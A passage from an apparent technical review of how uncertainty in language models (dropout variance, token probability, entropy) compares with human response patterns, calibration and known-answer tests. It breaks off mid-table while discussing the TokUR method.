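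The prediction was also reversed in 2024, so Mistral's variance would have matched the human fan effect if its copies had disagreed more about typical items, as GPT-2's did. The change from a reversed correlation to none could be due to the new task, the newer models or a different measure of spread.

The list experiment also does not compare decoder-only models with encoder-only ones. RoBERTa, the only encoder-only model, showed no fan effect even in its token probabilities. GPT-2 and Llama-2 also showed none, and Llama-3's effect was slight. Only Mistral and SOLAR showed a clear fan effect that variance could have missed.

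### Discarded answers

Before calculating correlations, Roberts and colleagues excluded answers with low probabilities. Anderson had found the fan effect in correct responses, so they wanted to keep only the missing items that the model classified as absent and the listed items it classified as present. In plots of the probabilities, they saw a separate group of higher values and set a cut-off below it. In the category experiment, the cut-off for "absent" was 0.35 for Mistral and 0.2 for SOLAR. With the people and places, it was 0.3 for Mistral and 0.45 for SOLAR.

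These cut-offs don't guarantee correct answers. For a missing item, SOLAR could give "absent" a probability of 0.25 and "present" 0.60, and the item would pass the cut-off of 0.2 even though the wrong answer is more probable. A simpler rule would be to keep a missing item whenever "absent" is more probable than "present". Researchers could set this rule before seeing the data and use it for every model.

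The cut-offs wouldn't normally create a fan effect where there was none, because removing low values from a data set usually weakens a correlation. But they could if most of the discarded answers concerned atypical items. Suppose "absent" has a probability of 0.60 for every typical missing item, 0.80 for half the atypical ones and 0.10 for the other half. The average for atypical items is 0.45, lower than for typical items. A cut-off of 0.35 removes the values of 0.10 and raises the atypical average to 0.80, so the trend reverses and looks like a fan effect.

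The paper plots the excluded answers for the category experiment but gives correlations only for the answers that passed the cut-off. Correlations at several cut-offs, for both probability and variance, would show how much the contrast between the two measures depends on the cut-off.

### The centre and spread of the same copies

In these experiments, "token probability" is the median probability across 50 copies of Mistral altered by dropout. The experiments therefore compare the median of those 50 probabilities with their spread. The paper doesn't report whether the unaltered Mistral shows the same fan effect.

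The median still showed a fan effect with dropout, so most copies must have been able to do the task reasonably well. This weakens the objection that dropout damaged the models so badly that their variance was meaningless, an objection that would be stronger if their developers had trained them without dropout.

A few badly damaged copies could still ruin the variance while barely changing the median. Suppose that 45 copies give "absent" a probability of 0.80 and five damaged copies give it 0.10. Removing those five would leave the median at 0.80 but reduce the standard deviation from 0.21 to zero. If dropout damages a few different copies for each prompt, the variance will mostly reflect which copies failed. The range containing the middle half of the copies would be a fairer counterpart to the median, because it also ignores a few extreme values.

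Even without damaged copies, 50 copies give a more precise estimate of the median probability than of its spread. Suppose "absent" has a probability of 0.80 for an atypical item and 0.75 for a typical one, and that dropout shifts the log-odds of both with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference of 0.05 is about four times the sampling error of a median. The standard deviation of the probability is 0.064 for the atypical item and 0.075 for the typical one, a difference of less than twice the sampling error of a standard deviation. A weak effect could therefore be detectable in token probability but not in variance. The effect may well be weak, since Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the fan effects may be small compared with the probabilities.

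In 2023, Roberts and colleagues recommended populations of 50 partly because they considered statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, "less important" than avoiding false positives. They reasoned that missing an effect was unlikely to do harm. That is reasonable for a study looking for human-like behaviour, but the argument against variance relies on not finding an effect, so low power would undermine it.

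### A shift in the average

In ACT-R, fan shifts the average activation but not its spread. If log-odds behave like activation, their spread across the copies shouldn't correlate with fan.

But Roberts and colleagues analysed the variance of probabilities, which can change even if the spread in log-odds doesn't. With a log-odds spread of 0.4, the approximation from earlier gives:

| Probability of "absent" | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
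|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.091 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.091 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.02 |

If Mistral's probabilities ranged from 0.35 for the most typical missing items to 0.65 for the least typical, the standard deviation would rise and then fall, so its correlation with typicality would be close to zero. The variance would show no fan effect, despite a strong one in the probabilities, because the probabilities were centred on 0.5. The standard deviation divided by the mean would still show the effect.

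If the probabilities ranged from 0.65 to 0.95, however, the standard deviation would be almost five times as large for the most typical items as for the least typical. A precisely measured correlation of zero would then be surprising, because dropout would have to disturb the atypical items much more on the log-odds scale, by just enough to cancel the effect of their higher probabilities. The variance result is therefore more informative if Mistral's answers were mostly confident.

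When the probability of "absent" is already below 0.5, a further drop usually makes the model more certain, because "present" becomes clearly the more likely answer. SOLAR's cut-off of 0.2 allows such cases. A lower token probability for typical items would then partly reflect greater confidence in a wrong answer, and neither variance nor entropy should be expected to rise as that probability falls.

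### How to tell a missing signal from a badly measured one

The first check is whether each item's variance is stable across groups of copies. Researchers could split the 50 copies into two groups of 25, calculate every item's variance in each group and correlate the results. A high correlation would mean that some items reliably cause more disagreement than others, so a lack of correlation with typicality would be a real finding. If the correlation between the groups were only 0.3, a true correlation of 0.40 between variance and typicality would appear as about 0.27 with all 50 copies, which would not be significant by Roberts and colleagues' criterion.

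If 60 items have an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.25. For the 30 or so items missing from a single list, it runs from about −0.36 to 0.36, which doesn't rule out a correlation as strong as the 0.3 cut-off. Researchers should test directly whether probability and variance differ in how strongly they correlate with typicality, because correlations with strengths of 0.32 and 0.28 are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

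Researchers could also repeat the analysis with the spread measured in log-odds. If this spread were stable for each item and unrelated to typicality, the fan effect would be a shift in the average, as ACT-R predicts. If it rose with typicality, the scale used in the original analysis would have hidden that relationship.

A positive control would show whether variance responds to difficulty in this task. Researchers could lengthen the lists until Mistral began to make mistakes, and check whether its copies disagreed more. If the copies didn't, the problem would extend well beyond the fan effect. If they did, but their disagreement still showed no relation to typicality on lists of ordinary length, that would be stronger evidence that the signal is missing.

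The final check is to make the copies in another way, such as by adding small random changes to the weights. Separately trained models would be better, but the PolyPythias models may be too small for the task. If variance was high on the same items across several kinds of population, and never followed the fan effect, dropout would be an unlikely explanation. If the results differed between populations, the 2024 result would apply only to variance produced by dropout.

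## Comparisons with how people answer surveys, quizzes and word-completion tasks

The main evidence that variance in decoder-only models is related to how people answer comes from opinion surveys. A 2025 preprint by Moore and colleagues compared eight measures of model uncertainty with the answers of thousands of Americans. Population variance was one of only three measures that correlated with the human data in most of the models. However, the preprint compared variance with the popularity of each answer, not with how much people disagreed. A correlation with popularity could come entirely from token probability. The group's later studies used many more questions but did not include variance.

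### Eight measures on 38 Pew questions

The questions came from the American Trends Panel, a regular survey by the Pew Research Center. Between 5,079 and 30,861 people had answered each one. Moore and colleagues chose opinion questions so that differences in knowledge between people and models wouldn't affect the comparison. They left out questions about personal experience and about subjects where opinion changes quickly.

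They tested Llama and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. A base model has learned only to continue text, while instruction tuning is further training that teaches it to follow requests and hold a conversation. The prompt listed the possible answers as A, B, C and so on, and asked for the label of the answer the model most agreed with. The eight measures were:

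| Measure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of each answer's label |
| Choice entropy | Entropy over the answer labels only |
| Top-k entropy | Entropy over the ten most probable tokens, whether or not they are labels |
| Vocabulary entropy | Entropy over every token |
| Nucleus size | Number of top tokens that together make up about 95% of the probability |
| Self-report | Probability that the model calls its own answer "best" or "worst" |
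| Population variance | Standard deviation of each label's probability across 30 dropout copies |
| Population self-report | Self-report across 30 dropout copies |

Only top-k entropy, token probability and population variance reached a correlation of 0.3 in most models. Top-k entropy matched the human data better in smaller models, while the other two matched it better in larger ones. Moore and colleagues kept this conclusion in the abstract of the version the FLAIRS conference published in 2026. In the preprint, they suggested that token probability and variance might work well in models above 8 billion parameters, but called for further study.

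### Popularity instead of disagreement

For the entropy measures, Moore and colleagues calculated the entropy of people's answers to each question and checked whether the model's entropy was high on the same questions. For variance, they compared each option's standard deviation across the copies with the share of people who chose that option.

The share of people who choose an option doesn't measure uncertainty. If 90% of people answer yes and 10% answer no, the two shares are very different, but the question has only one level of disagreement. Variance across copies of the model is the same for both options if their probabilities add up to 1 in every copy, because a copy that raises yes by 0.05 must lower no by 0.05.

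With three or more options, variance can correlate with vote shares just because it rises with token probability. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and dropout shifts the log-odds of each with a standard deviation of 0.4. By the earlier approximation, the standard deviations of the probabilities are 0.100, 0.084, 0.051 and 0.019. These correlate with the probabilities at 0.96, even though the log-odds of all four options vary equally. Other probabilities would give a similar result. At most one option can have a probability above 0.5, so p(1 − p) always ranks the options of a single question in the same order as p, apart from ties.

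If a model's token probabilities match vote shares, we should therefore expect its variances to match them too. Both measures were more human-like in larger models, which fits this explanation.

A partial correlation that holds token probability constant would show whether variance helps predict vote share beyond what probability already does. For example, if vote share correlates at 0.40 with probability and 0.35 with variance, and probability and variance correlate at 0.90 with each other, the partial correlation between variance and vote share is about −0.03, so variance adds almost nothing.

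The sign of the correlation also matters, because the 0.3 threshold applied to both positive and negative correlations. If variance measures uncertainty about an answer, it should be lower for the answers most people chose, making the correlation negative. If it follows token probability, the correlation should be positive. A negative correlation would be much better evidence that variance measures uncertainty, because it would have appeared despite the effect of token probability.

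The paper also leaves some doubt about what the researchers measured. Its formula uses the standard deviation of each label's probability, but its results section refers to the standard deviation of the "logit output". The factor p(1 − p) applies to probabilities, not logits, so a correlation based on logits would be harder to attribute to token probability.

A more direct test would give each question a single score for disagreement among the copies, such as mutual information, and compare it with the entropy of people's answers. It would help to use the same copies for every question, as Roberts and colleagues did in 2023, because Moore and colleagues made 30 new copies for each question. The test would also need more than 38 questions, since with 38 a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

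Moore and colleagues also used a regression to predict the entropy of people's answers from the measures that give one value per question. On questions the regression hadn't been fitted to, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 with human entropy. They left out variance and token probability, which have a value for every option, so the regression doesn't show whether variance would have improved the predictions.

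The Pew result is therefore evidence that variance in decoder-only models is related to human answers, but it doesn't show that variance is related to human uncertainty.

### Nearly 3,000 Roper questions

Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 2,998 questions from the Roper Center's archive of opinion polls. They used ten Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They considered only measures available from a single run, which excluded dropout variance.

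In every model, nine entropy measures had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the entropy of people's answers. They included choice entropy, entropy over the whole vocabulary, and top-k entropy for values of k from 5 to 100. The correlation for top-1 probability, which is the probability of the most probable token, didn't consistently reach 0.3.

The models' answers were much less human-like than their entropies. Their top answer matched the most common human answer on 27% to 43% of questions, compared with about 26.5% expected by chance. Moore and colleagues also compared how models and people ranked the options. On average, models and people put 44% to 51% of pairs of options in opposite orders, compared with 50% expected from random rankings.

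Entropy can match even when preferences don't, because it ignores which option has which probability. Here are two invented questions, each with three options:

| Question | People's answers | Model's probabilities | Entropy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.80 |
| Second | 40%, 35%, 25% | 25%, 35%, 40% | 1.08 |

The model ranks the options in exactly the opposite order to people, yet its entropy is the same as theirs on both questions. A high correlation between entropies therefore means that the model spreads its probability more widely on questions where people's answers are more spread out, though it can still favour answers that few people choose.

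Top-1 probability can fail where entropy succeeds because only entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other options.

### The number of options

The number of options could explain part of the Roper result. The maximum entropy rises with the number of options, from 0.69 for two to 1.61 for five. The Roper questions had an average of 3.77 options, but the number varied, and the paper's entropy formula doesn't divide by the maximum. People and models could therefore both have higher entropy on questions with more options, whatever the questions are about.

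Differences in the number of options could produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose half the questions have two options and half have five. The entropy of people's answers averages 0.55 for the first group and 1.25 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. If a model gave every option the same probability, whatever the question, its entropy would have a correlation of about 0.81 with people's. The real models didn't behave this simply, but a correlation of 0.5 is hard to interpret without separate results for questions with the same number of options.

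An earlier paper, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), found no such match. It tested 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs. The entropy of people's answers varies from question to question, but the models' answers didn't show this variation. On average, the models' answers were no closer to those of the US population than to a uniform distribution. The census survey asks people about their own lives, such as their work and housing, whereas Moore and colleagues tried to filter out personal questions. This may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, because a model has no job or home to report.

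Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that the order and labels of the options strongly influenced the models' responses. A model with a bias towards "A", regardless of which option it labels, will rank the options badly. In the Roper study, Moore and colleagues shuffled the options of each question once and showed every model the same order. Shuffling keeps a bias towards "A" from consistently favouring one kind of answer, but the bias still adds noise to each ranking. Averaging over several orders would show whether the models' opinions are as unlike people's as they appear. Moore and colleagues suggest that prompting also matters, since earlier work that asked about each option separately had found more human-like preferences.

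The Roper paper also repeated the analysis on the 38 Pew questions and got partly different results. Entropy over the whole vocabulary passed the 0.3 threshold in every model, although the first paper had described its similarity to human uncertainty as low. Top-k entropy no longer seemed to depend on model size in the larger set of questions. The trend with model size found for variance came from the same 38 questions, so it also needs checking on a larger set.

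### Calibration on exam questions

Uncertainty that resembles people's is of little use as a warning unless it also indicates when the model is likely to be wrong. Moore and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in many academic subjects. Choice entropy worked best, and in nearly every model and subject it had a mild to moderate correlation with wrong answers. The main exception was the smallest Llama model, for which the correlation was weak in every subject.

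Top-k entropy was less reliable and worked best when k was 10. One model, an instruction-tuned Mistral, was right slightly more often when it seemed less certain, by every measure except choice entropy. Yet its entropy had matched people's on the Roper questions, so alignment with human uncertainty doesn't guarantee calibration.

A second test split the exam questions into those the model was more certain about and those it was less certain about. In each group, the researchers compared how often the model chose A, B, C and D with how often each was the correct label. How closely these frequencies matched differed significantly between the groups for nearly all models and measures. But the test compares only totals, so a model that answers B and then A when the correct answers are A and then B would match perfectly despite getting both questions wrong.

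### Quizzes and reading tests

In 2026, Moore and colleagues extended the work to 30 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families. Half were base models and the other half were instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Besides MMLU, they used three datasets that record how people answered:

| Dataset | Questions | Options per question | Match between model uncertainty and human entropy |
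|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQA, in the style of the game show *Family Feud* | 8,724 | 5.0 on average | Very weak but consistent |
| CamChoice, reading comprehension | 504 | 4 | Present in some models only |
| Coane, general knowledge | 421 | 4 | The strongest of the three |

This time they divided the entropy of people's answers by its maximum, which puts questions with different numbers of options on the same scale. Of the three datasets, ProtoQA is the most similar to the Roper polls, because its questions have no correct answer and the number of options varies. The very weak correlations on ProtoQA therefore make it more likely that the number of options contributed to the Roper result. The comparison isn't exact, because asking what might protect you from the sun at the beach is quite different from asking about politics.

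Model uncertainty probably matches variation in people's answers better on general knowledge because facts that few people know also appear less often in training text. People give more varied answers when few of them know the fact, and the model is uncertain about it too. This would make entropy a useful indicator of which questions people find difficult. It wouldn't show that models and people are uncertain for the same reasons when a question is clear but requires weighing competing considerations.

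Model size had no consistent relationship with how closely the models' uncertainty matched people's. The paper describes the overall alignment as weak to moderate, although the models' internal activations predicted human entropy better than their output did. It covers only measures that come from a single run and leaves those that need several, such as dropout variance, to future work. The Pew study therefore remains the only one of the three to compare variance with people's answers.

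### Response times and open answers

The Coane dataset also includes average response times, which Moore and colleagues used to measure the uncertainty of individuals. When people chose from four options, their response times correlated with the uncertainty of some models but not others. Response times matched model uncertainty less consistently than the entropy of people's answers did, perhaps because response times also depend on things other than uncertainty.

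The same dataset records how long people took to answer the questions that had no answer options. On these questions, the models' uncertainty showed almost no relationship with people's. Moore and colleagues tried the average entropy over the whole generated text, the average over the answer alone, and the entropy of the first token. Only Falcon 3 10B's entropy correlated significantly with response time, and that correlation disappeared when they excluded the text after the answer.

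This is a serious limitation, because people usually ask chatbots open questions. But the lack of options may not be the only cause. Human uncertainty on open answers was measured by response time, which had given inconsistent results even with four options. Comparing the entropy of people's open answers with the models' entropy would separate the effect of the format from that of the human measure.

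When a question is open-ended, a model can also be uncertain about how to word its answer. After a question about Paul McCartney's band, it could begin with "The", "Beatles" or "He", and the entropy of the first token would reflect that choice as well as any doubt about the band. The prompt asked for a short answer in brackets to reduce this problem. A list of labelled options mostly removes it, because every answer then begins with a single letter.

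Studies of moral choices also suggest that models show less indecision than individual people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) let models choose to flip a coin, to check whether they had seemed decisive only because they had no way to express indecision. People still showed more indecision than the models.

Reading is another measure of individual behaviour, since how people read depends partly on how well they can predict the next word. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that recent models predict the next word better than earlier ones but explain reading behaviour less well. They argue that this is because the models now predict words much better than human readers can. A model trained on far more text than a person has read may assign a probability close to 1 to a word that surprises that person. If they are right, making token probabilities more accurate would make them less like an individual's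 expectations.

### The effect of instruction tuning

In the 2026 study, instruction tuning made the models' uncertainty less human-like. On the multiple-choice version of the Coane questions, Moore and colleagues found that nearly every measure aligned less closely with human uncertainty after tuning. Calibration also got worse on many measures, although a few were better calibrated after tuning when the answers were open.

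Instruction tuning had the opposite effect on the models' choice of answer in the Roper study. All five tuned models agreed with the most common human answer more often than their base versions did. For the larger Llama model, agreement rose from 36% to 43%. Training a model to give the answer most people want may also teach it to put nearly all its probability on that answer, so that it chooses the popular answer more often but its probabilities indicate less about how many people disagree.

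Instruction tuning also matters for the doubt about variance. If a tuned model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99 on almost every question, its copies have little room to differ, so differences in variance between questions would be small and hard to distinguish from random differences between copies. A study of variance should therefore report base and instruction-tuned models separately.

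### Are the models better calibrated than people?

Moore and colleagues concluded that the models tended to be better calibrated than people. On the multiple-choice Coane questions, every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure. People's calibration error was 0.226 when the researchers derived confidence from the entropy of their answers, and 0.210 when they used response time. For open answers, it was 0.445.

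The figures for models and people measure different things. For models, the researchers sorted questions into groups by confidence and compared average confidence with average accuracy in each group. For people, they compared confidence with accuracy on each question separately. Within a group, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose confidence is 0.6 on two questions, and the true accuracy is 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other. The grouped error is zero, but the average error per question is 0.3.

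The human "confidence" is inferred from the entropy of people's answers and from their response times, not from what they said about their own answers. If nearly everyone chose the same wrong answer, the low entropy would count as high confidence, even if each person was guessing. Response times have to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the calibration error depends on how this is done. It would be fairer to ask people how confident they were and calculate their error in the same way as for the models.

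### Predicting the next word

Word-completion tasks test token probability more directly than surveys, because people predict the next word, as the model does. For the Provo Corpus, about 40 people suggested the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 passages, after reading the passage up to that point. If 30 of the 40 people suggest the same word, a model that matched the distribution of human answers would give that word a probability of about 0.75.

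Ilia and Aziz measured the distance between the two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities and halving the total. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average. The distance from people was 0.64 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for BLOOM, which is more than a thousand times as large as GPT-2. It was 0.76 for ChatGPT, and rose to 0.82 when ChatGPT was asked to list 40 possible words at once.

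The human figure of 0.42 is high partly because each half had only about 20 answers, so the halves would differ even if everyone shared the same probabilities. GPT-2's distributions came from 1,000 samples per context, so they had less of this error. The gap between 0.42 and 0.64 therefore probably understates the real difference. Ilia and Aziz estimated that they would have to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones to get distances like those between people.

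GPT-2 did better when the context left few choices, such as after a verb that needs a particular preposition. It did worst where people suggested many different words. The results were similar when Ilia and Aziz grouped words by meaning or part of speech, so different choices of synonym don't fully explain the mismatch. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found a comparable pattern in people's judgements of 1,618 real-life moral dilemmas. Models reproduced the judgements on which people largely agreed, but matched people much less closely when they disagreed with each other.

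A model can give the wrong probabilities to individual words and still have an entropy close to people's. In *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026) compared entropies directly, using sentence completions in German and English. Of the models they tested, GPT-4o matched human entropy best, but how well it did depended heavily on the prompt and on how they obtained the probabilities. Reading the probabilities from the model gave the smallest errors, while repeated sampling better reproduced the spread of human entropy across sentences. They concluded that models can approximate human entropy but can't replace human data.

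They also found that they needed 81 responses in English and 111 in German to get a stable entropy estimate for 90% of the sentences. Twenty could be enough for very predictable sentences, but unpredictable ones needed many more. The 40 responses per context in the Provo Corpus may therefore be too few for the open-ended contexts where models do worst.

### Training models on several answers

Ilia and Aziz suspected that models fail to reproduce human variety because most contexts occur only once in their training text, with one continuation. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this by training GPT-2 and an instruction-tuned Mistral on the human answers in the Provo Corpus. They kept some passages aside for testing. The table gives the average distance from people on these passages:

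| Training | GPT-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Original passages, one continuation each | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common human answer only | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human group | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on the original passages made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from familiarity with that type of text. Learning all the human answers closed about 85% of the gap to the human benchmark for Mistral, but only 35% for GPT-2. Most of the improvement came from learning the most common answer. Learning the full range of answers added a further 0.064 for Mistral and 0.006 for GPT-2.

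After training on several answers, Mistral became worse at factual questions with one correct answer, while GPT-2, which had done badly on them before, improved slightly. Groot and colleagues show that training on suitable data can make token probabilities much more human-like, but it may also make the model less accurate. They didn't test whether the training also changed the variance across dropout copies.

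### Simulated populations

Dropout is one way to make a population from a single model. To simulate survey respondents, researchers often use other methods, such as giving the model many descriptions of imaginary people or raising its temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether such populations are as varied as real ones in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*.

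In one experiment, real and simulated people twice chose the colour that best matched each of 199 words, such as "chalk". In the human data, answers from two different people differed more than two answers from the same person, so people had different associations and weren't just inconsistent.

None of the models came close to the human score for differences between individuals. Adding random or scrambled text to the prompt increased variety more than describing an imaginary person did. Further training on human or AI preferences, which developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful, tended to reduce variety.

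In a second experiment, people and simulated populations judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model estimated a 43% probability that people held more than one concept of a given animal, and 69% for a given politician. The estimates for the simulated populations were mostly well below the human ones and generally didn't rise from animals to politicians. A simulated population can therefore contain many different descriptions of people without reproducing which subjects divide real people.

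Dropout can make a model's choices more human-like, but whether its variance tracks human uncertainty is a separate question. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They measured the strength of nine preferences in each model, such as favouring young people over old people, and compared them with results from a large human survey. With a dropout rate of 0.1 in the attention layers, the preferences of 24 models moved closer to those of people. The distance from human preferences fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B, but increased slightly for some other models.

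Random disturbance could produce this improvement without any special resemblance to human thinking. If a model always saves the younger group and people do so only most of the time, anything that makes the model less consistent will bring it closer to them. Kwon and colleagues found that improvements in the match with people were related to increases in mutual information. But they calculated mutual information across different dilemmas, so it measured how much the model's answer depended on the dilemma, not how much copies of the model disagreed about the same one.

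Murthy and colleagues' method would suit dropout populations well. Researchers could use the same 50 copies for every question and compare the variation within each copy, which comes from its own probabilities, with the variation between copies, which is the population variance. If human participants answered each question twice, researchers could also check whether variation between copies is high on questions where people have lasting differences, and whether variation within copies is high on questions where people change their minds.

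## Tests of both measures where the answer is known

Measures of uncertainty can be tested on problems where researchers know how uncertain a model should be, or at least which of its answers are wrong. This test is stricter than a comparison with human answers, which can't show whether a measure is accurate because people can be confident and wrong. Dropout variance has given mixed results on such problems. Token probability helps to identify wrong answers, but it can be far from the true odds when a prompt describes a random event whose odds are known.

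### The Bayesian argument for dropout

Bayesian statistics varies a network's weights according to how plausible they are given the training data. The resulting networks make different predictions only where the data leave the answer open, so the variance of their predictions measures what the model hasn't learned from the data.

Gal and Ghahramani's argument that dropout approximates this has roughly these steps:

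1. Replace the exact distribution over weights with a simpler one, in which each unit is either present or missing at random.
2. Adjust the weights to bring the simple distribution as close as possible to the exact one.
3. To do this, find weights that explain the data well on average across the random masks, without moving too far from the starting assumptions.
4. Note that ordinary training with dropout, plus a penalty on large weights, does almost the same thing.
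5. Conclude that drawing new masks after training amounts to drawing networks from the fitted distribution.

The fourth step requires dropout during training. Without it, the masks don't represent explanations that fit the data.

Even if a network was trained with dropout, the spread may not shrink as the data increase. Suppose one unit adds 1 to the logit of "bird" and the dropout rate is 0.1. Dropout software rescales the surviving units, so the unit contributes 1.11 in 90% of the copies and 0 in the rest. The standard deviation of its contribution is 0.33, whether the network learned the weight from ten examples or ten million. If ten units each add 0.1 instead, the standard deviation falls to about 0.11. Training with dropout encourages the network to distribute contributions in this way, but the spread still depends on the dropout rate and the network's design as well as on the evidence.

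### Which models had dropout in training

Caiado and Hahsler, in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, describe a dropout rate of 0.1 as a common default for transformers and cite the BERT paper for it. GPT-2 appeared a few months after BERT, and OpenAI probably used a similar rate. Llama's developers did not use dropout, as Grünefeld and colleagues noted. Mistral's design closely resembles Llama's, so its developers probably didn't use dropout either. A model's published configuration file is not enough by itself to establish the original dropout rate, because the rate it lists applies to any further training and may be different.

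For Llama, and probably for Mistral, a dropout population therefore lacks Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian justification. Its variance measures how much a prediction depends on units that were always available during training. Of the two main results about variance, the reversed typicality trend came from GPT-2, where the justification may well apply, but the missing fan effect came from Mistral and its descendant SOLAR, where it probably doesn't.

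Direct tests are stronger evidence than the derivation, because a measure can work without a Bayesian justification or fail in practice despite having one.

### A gap in the data

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested dropout on a problem where the correct pattern of uncertainty is easy to see. They trained a small network to reproduce a wavy curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points. The inputs ran from −1.3 to 1.3, but the training data had no points between −0.5 and 0.5. A good measure of uncertainty should rise inside this gap and beyond both ends of the data.

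They compared dropout with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities directly to possible curves, and a Bayesian neural network, which draws many complete sets of weights according to how well they explain the data. Both Bayesian methods became more uncertain in the gap and outside the training range. The variance from dropout, at a rate of 0.15, was roughly the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional test with a circular hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

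Repeating the one-dimensional test with different random starting weights changed the predicted curve, but the variance between dropout masks stayed about as flat. When Djupskås and colleagues combined networks trained from different starting weights, however, the uncertainty did rise where data were scarce, because the networks agreed near the data and diverged away from it. The combined result looked even more like those of the Bayesian methods when the researchers trained the networks without dropout.

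The dropout variance did increase when the researchers made the training points noisier, but it still didn't rise in the gap. If dropout behaves similarly in language models, copies might disagree more after prompts that people continue in many different ways than after prompts about unfamiliar things. This would fit the earlier conjecture that GPT-2's copies disagree more about robins because a sentence about a robin has more plausible continuations. A rare bird such as a dotterel would correspond to the gap, and its rarity alone wouldn't make the copies disagree.

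Djupskås and colleagues tested the method on a curve with one input, which is much simpler than a language model, and they say that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject it. But their result removes a reason to assume that a dropout population measures missing knowledge.

### Accuracy under dropout

Caiado and Hahsler tested 14 encoder-only and five decoder-only language models, with about 4 million to 355 million parameters. They trained each model to judge answers true or false. On half the items, which tested what they called memory, the model judged whether an answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage was correct. On the other half, which tested reasoning, it judged whether a sentence was a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They then ran each model 100 times on 200 test items with dropout on.

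At a dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 models were less accurate than with dropout off. A RoBERTa model that other researchers had already specialised in answering questions lost the most accuracy, falling from 73.5% to 49.7%. An ALBERT model fell from 64.0% to 48.9%. Guessing would score 50%, since half the statements were true. The variation in the two models' scores between runs also looks like guessing, with standard deviations of 3.1 percentage points for RoBERTa and 3.4 for ALBERT, close to the 3.5 expected from tossing a coin for each of 200 items.

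For these two models, the variance would mostly reflect the damage from dropout. Most of the others lost much less accuracy. Only five lost more than four points, and all five were encoder-only. GPT-2 Medium had the second-highest accuracy of any model with dropout on, at 72.2%. So the results don't support the idea that decoder-only models are especially fragile under dropout, which might otherwise have explained GPT-2's odd variance.

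Higher rates seemed to hurt memory much more than reasoning:

| Dropout in attention layers | Dropout in feed-forward layers | Memory accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Caiado and Hahsler suggest that memory depends on precise circuits, while reasoning is spread across many pathways and still works when some are lost. But average reasoning accuracy was barely above chance before they added dropout, so dropout could lower it almost no further. A fair comparison would need models that can do both tasks.

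The study also measured spread differently from the typicality and fan experiments, using the standard deviation of each model's overall accuracy across the 100 runs. If a model got the first half of the items right in one run and the second half right in the next, its accuracy would be 50% both times and the spread would be zero, although every answer had changed. A model that always answered "true" would also have zero spread. GPT-Neo's reported spread was 0.000, which could mean that its answers were robust, that it gave every item the same answer, or that the software failed to apply dropout to it.

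Researchers could use the same 100 runs to test dropout variance properly. For each item, they could calculate how much the probability of "true" varied across runs, then check whether the variance was higher for items the intact model got wrong. They could test token probability the same way.

### Random changes to attention weights

Zhang and colleagues' method, TokUR, comes closer to that comparison, using decoder-only models that developers had trained on recent data. To add noise to a model's attention weights, it first breaks each weight matrix into components, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. It then adds random noise along the eight strongest:

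altered weights = original weights + (eight strongest output directions × random noise)

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The intact model generates the answer, and altered copies then calculate probabilities for each token in it. TokUR uses these probabilities to compute the entropy split described earlier, with an aleatoric part (the copies' average entropy) and an epistemic part (their disagreement). It sums each part over all the tokens to score the whole answer.

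Zhang and colleagues checked whether these scores were higher for wrong answers to mathematics problems. They used a statistic called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure would score 50% and a perfect one 100%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Measure | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | Harder problems (DeepScaleR) |
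|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between copies, summed | 78.3% | 82.9% | 84.9% |
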